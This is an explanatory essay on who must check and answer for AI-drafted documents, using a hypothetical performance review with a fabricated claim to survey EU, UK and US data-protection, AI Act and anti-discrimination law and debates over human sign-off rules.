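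Suppose 20% of unchecked drafts contain a fabricated statement, careful checking halves this to 10%, and half of all signatories check. A letter labelled only "AI was used" then has a 15% chance of containing a fabricated statement. If signatories truthfully stated whether they had checked, the committee could separate the letters with a 10% risk from those with a 20% risk. If all signatories claimed to have checked, whether or not they had, the risk for a letter with that claim would be 15% again, and the committee would learn nothing from the claim.

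These numbers are invented, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of statement on reference letters. In the closest study, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people learned that a human had reviewed the AI's output. But "a human reviewed this" is nearly as vague as "AI was used" and gives the reader nothing to verify. A better experiment would give committees letters with known errors and measure whether a specific statement helps them decide which claims to believe. It should also include letters written without AI, because professors can misremember too.

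## Who must check the document and answer for it?

Nothing requires people who sign a document to say what they checked, so someone described in a faulty document may have to rely on the law. Suppose that Anna Reyes has finished her master's degree and works as a chemist. Her manager gives a chatbot some rough notes and signs the performance review it returns. One sentence falsely blames her for two deadlines that a colleague missed. Another calls her a supportive colleague who "can do the job", which is weaker than the manager's note that she led the redesign of a process. A promotion panel reads the review and turns her down.

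Reyes would want to see the review and the notes behind it, have the errors corrected, and get the decision reversed or be compensated. Her chances depend on where she works. They also depend on which of the two sentences she challenges, because it is much easier to correct a false fact through the law than a grudging opinion.

### Seeing and correcting the review in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the UK's version of it entitle Reyes to a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her, normally within a month. That data includes the review and, if the employer kept them, the manager's notes and the chatbot's earlier drafts, apart from details that would unfairly expose other people.

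In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts confidential references for jobs, training or education from the right of access, whether the subject asks the writer or the recipient. An ordinary performance review would not normally qualify.

Both versions of the GDPR also require personal data to be accurate and let people have inaccurate data corrected. Reyes has a strong case against the sentence about deadlines, because project records can prove it false. "Can do the job" is an opinion, and her disagreement alone does not make it inaccurate, but she could still ask to add her own statement to the file.

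A 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may give Reyes a better argument. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, wanted to see his marked script. The court held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data. It said a candidate could not use the right of correction to improve wrong answers, but a comment might be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner thought. A generated sentence can easily be inaccurate in this way. If Reyes's manager thought highly of her and never noticed the phrase, the review misreports the manager's opinion. The argument fails if the manager now defends the phrase, and nobody appears to have used it to challenge a generated review.

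Correcting the file does not reopen the promotion decision. To get compensation under the GDPR, Reyes would have to show that the employer broke the rules and that the breach caused her damage. She could also claim discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 or the national laws that implement the EU's equality directives. If she produced facts from which a court could infer that her sex or race played a part, the employer would have to disprove discrimination. One weak sentence would prove little, but a name-swap test showing that the tool regularly undersells women might help supply those facts.

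### Is a decision automated if a panel makes it?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer cannot avoid this restriction by having someone click "approve". According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to automate such decisions, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

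Neither rule fits Reyes's case well, because both concern how people make a decision, not how the documents they rely on were written. Her panel may have debated for an hour, which would be plenty of human involvement in the decision, even though the draft it was debating was unreviewed.

In 2023 the Court of Justice closed a similar gap for credit scores. It ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Reyes could argue that the panel likewise drew strongly on the chatbot's text. But the manager signed the text before it reached the panel, and a paragraph of prose leaves much more to decide than a number does. She would probably lose unless the panel simply followed the reviews' recommendations.

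### When drafting becomes high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the draft itself. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those meant to evaluate workers' performance or to decide on promotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where drafting falls. The classification depends on what the tool is for:

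| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Generates appraisals that feed directly into employee files | High-risk |
| Polishes a promotion report after the manager has written the reasons and set the rating | Exempt |
| Compiles attendance records for managers without judging anyone | Exempt |
| Gives feedback on voluntary training to the employee alone | Outside the category |

Reyes's review is closest to the first row, since the chatbot turned rough notes into an evaluation. The promotion report is exempt because the manager completed the evaluation before using the software, which adds no new content. Checking the output afterwards does not have the same effect. The European Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. It also treats a decision as the system's when a person formally makes it but relies significantly on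 the system's output.

An employer might reply that the category covers systematic evaluation, not one manager's use of a chatbot, or might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. That exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemptions offer employers "limited relief".

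Managers mostly use general-purpose chatbots, and these can count as high-risk too. According to the European Commission, if a developer markets a chatbot for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot is considered intended for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the developer does exclude appraisals and an employer adopts the chatbot for them anyway, the employer may take on the developer's legal duties.

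Reference letters probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act covers systems that determine admission to education, so a model that ranks university applicants would be high-risk. A chatbot that a professor uses to draft a letter is more like the draft's example of a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs, which is exempt from the hiring rules because the employer does not control it. But the draft gives no example about references. Care records may or may not fall in the category. The Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential services, including long-term care, and a summary that shapes such an evaluation does more than clerical work.

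None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment and education systems. Systems in use before the rules start are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The classification guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts.

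From December 2027, employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, according to the article on deployers' duties reproduced by Springlex. The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the requirement. Someone in Reyes's position will also be able to demand an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that this right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one. An explanation would help Reyes find out that a chatbot wrote the sentence about the deadlines, but it would not get her the promotion.

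Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so an employee there would rely on data protection and equality law. Under English law, an employer who writes a careless and inaccurate reference can also owe damages to the person it describes, as *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) established. Someone who signed a chatbot's draft without checking it would find it hard to argue that they had taken care.

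### What American law covers

US federal law gives private-sector employees no general right to see or correct a performance review, but some state laws do. California lets employees inspect their personnel records, and its privacy law lets people who work for larger businesses request corrections to inaccurate personal information. In Illinois, employees who dispute something in their file can attach a written reply.

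The main federal claim is discrimination. According to the blog Law and the Workplace, AI tools could lead an employer to breach Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin, or the laws on age and disability. These laws apply whether a person or a model wrote the review, but they do not make a statement unlawful just because it is false. If the chatbot would have invented the same missed deadlines for a man, Reyes has no claim under Title VII. She could sue for defamation, but employers usually have a defence for good-faith statements to colleagues who need to know.

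She could allege that her employer treated her differently because of her sex, or that a neutral practice, such as using the tool, disproportionately harms women. The second claim requires data on many employees. Suppose skewed reviews reduce women's promotion rate from 20% to 18%, while men's stays at 20%. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which, like the parity ratio in the Jobindex study, divides women's rate by men's. Here it is 18% ÷ 20% = 0.9.

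A long-standing rule of thumb treats ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this one would attract no attention. A statistician would need data on about 6,000 women and 6,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. Few employers consider that many people for promotion. In April 2025 the president also ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves them mostly to private lawyers.

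States and cities have added rules on AI, and they differ mainly in how much the software must contribute to the decision:

| Rule | What brings a tool under it | Would Reyes's review count? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion | Probably not |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on promotion and other job decisions | Probably, if the effect is discriminatory |
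| California, civil rights rules | A computational process that makes or "facilitates" a decision about a job or promotion | Probably |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably not |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output that "materially influences" a decision | Unclear |

New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios from the tool's scores or selections. A paragraph of prose has no selection rate, so the auditor would have no ratio to calculate. The city's rules also limit the law to tools whose output outweighs every other factor or overrides human conclusions. An employer could therefore avoid the audit by replacing a score with a generated narrative, even if the narrative influenced the panel just as much.

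Illinois took the opposite approach. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, defines AI by outputs that include "content" and expressly covers generative AI. Employers must also notify workers when they use AI for promotion and similar decisions. Reyes would still have to prove a discriminatory effect, so the law would help her challenge the phrase "can do the job" only if the tool describes women that way more often than men.

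California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, are nearly as broad. They exclude ordinary word processing, but a chatbot that composes an evaluation does more than that. From January 2027, employers must also comply with the state's separate privacy rules. Those rules exempt decisions in which a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

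### Colorado's exception for drafting

Colorado's law explicitly covers drafting. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it.

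The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes any tool that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information "for human review of administrative processing". It also excludes software used to present information for human review, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Reyes's employer would argue that the chatbot only drafted. She could answer that judging a chemist's work is not administrative processing, and that "can do the job" is an inference about her.

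She would also need to show that the sentence affected the result and was more than a trivial factor in it. The state attorney general may issue rules to clarify that test. The law firm Proskauer advises employers that use such tools for promotion or performance management to start identifying which ones the law may cover.

If the Colorado statute covers the review, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of refusing Reyes the promotion. She can have the false deadlines corrected, but the statute does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly requires that person to have training and the power to override the decision, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. For Reyes, that evidence would include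 the project records. However, the employer owes her this reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects that many likely users of these systems are exempt from the new law and that individuals cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it. People can still bring claims under the state's existing discrimination law. Courts would divide the fault between the employer and the tool's developer, and neither could use the AI's involvement as a defence.

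### What employers and public bodies require

Many employers already have their own rules, which apply whatever happens to the legislation. JPMorgan's managers, for instance, may not let AI set a performance score. Such a ban keeps a tool outside the scope of laws like New York's, which cover tools that produce a score or recommendation. It helps employers less in Europe, where the draft guidelines treat a generated appraisal as high-risk even if the manager chooses the rating.

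Some lawyers would also restrict how managers produce the text. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), David Walton of the law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to start with content written by a person, rather than give the tool unorganised notes and ask for a full review. His advice matches the EU's exemption for polishing finished reports. Citigroup's tool, by contrast, writes the first draft. In the same article, Lauren Hicks of Ogletree Deakins warns about bias in a review because bonuses, promotions and layoffs all draw on performance reviews, so each later decision "inherits that bias".

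Sign-off rules are common in public bodies too. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a person to make the final decision when the potential impact is high. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that British social workers assume full responsibility for what transcription tools produce, but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and how much checking they think is needed. Two signed records from the same council can therefore have been checked very differently.

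Organisations with several layers of approval also miss errors. James Arrowsmith, a partner at Browne Jacobson, cites West Midlands Police, which included an AI fabrication in an intelligence report before a football match. Arrowsmith says the fabrication undermined the whole decision-making process.

Few organisations seem to require managers to keep the notes and prompts behind a draft, though this may be the most useful rule for someone like Reyes. Without the notes, she cannot show that "led the redesign" became "supportive colleague", and her employer cannot tell whether the manager or the model introduced the deadlines. Colorado will require employers to keep compliance records for three years. California's civil rights rules require four years for a covered system's inputs and outputs, which would probably include the prompt. In Europe, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer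 than necessary, but an employer could justify holding the notes until the time for appeals has passed.

Company rules also depend on managers knowing about them. Law and the Workplace reports that in Resume Builder's survey of US managers, 24% of those who used AI to manage people had received no training in how to do so ethically, and most relied mainly on general-purpose chatbots.

### Does a signature improve the check?

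Critics of sign-off rules argue that the rules shift blame without improving the document. The best-known version of this argument is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies on how governments should supervise algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the promise of a human catching mistakes makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, while the agencies and developers avoid responsibility for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

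The first objection fits the evidence on drafts fairly well. Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed each planted error, although they were reviewing the replies as their own. Reyes's manager could have caught the false deadlines by checking the project records. But the manager could not have discovered that the tool undersells women by checking one review, however carefully, so holding the manager responsible for that skew would be unfair and ineffective.

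Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. The equivalent for performance reviews would be for an employer to test its drafting tool and its managers before relying on either.

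A good argument for keeping the signature is that readers have no reason to believe a reference or review unless somebody vouches for it, but this does not show that signing makes people check the document. The person described does not need a signature to have someone to sue, because discrimination claims in Britain and the United States normally run against the employer, whoever signed. Inside the organisation, a sign-off rule mostly determines whom the employer disciplines.

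A better reply to the objection is that Green studied government algorithms, many of which produce predictions that an official cannot independently verify. A manager who has worked with Reyes for a year knows things the model was not given, and can discard the draft and write the review alone. The objection is weaker for that manager than for one who took over her team last month.

The newer laws also avoid some of what Green criticised. Under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement does not exempt a tool from the high-risk rules, and the Act adds separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. Colorado's definition of human review specifies evidence, training and authority, whereas older policies often required only that a person be involved. But Reyes can request that review only after she has lost the promotion.

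The AI Act is less convincing on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. Providers must enable managers to be aware of the bias, but employers decide how much time managers have to check a document and whether they have the notes at hand. Awareness alone may also achieve little. In the experiment with Italian and German professionals, a warning about discrimination did not make people less likely to follow the biased model.

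An employer can measure whether oversight works. The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. It covers high-risk systems in general, but the idea would suit performance reviews. An employer could give managers practice drafts about their own staff, with a few false statements and omissions planted in them, and count how many the managers correct with and without the source notes. If they caught most of the errors only when they had the notes and an extra 20 minutes, the sign-off rule would need to guarantee both. The employer would still have to run name-swap tests on the tool to find skew.
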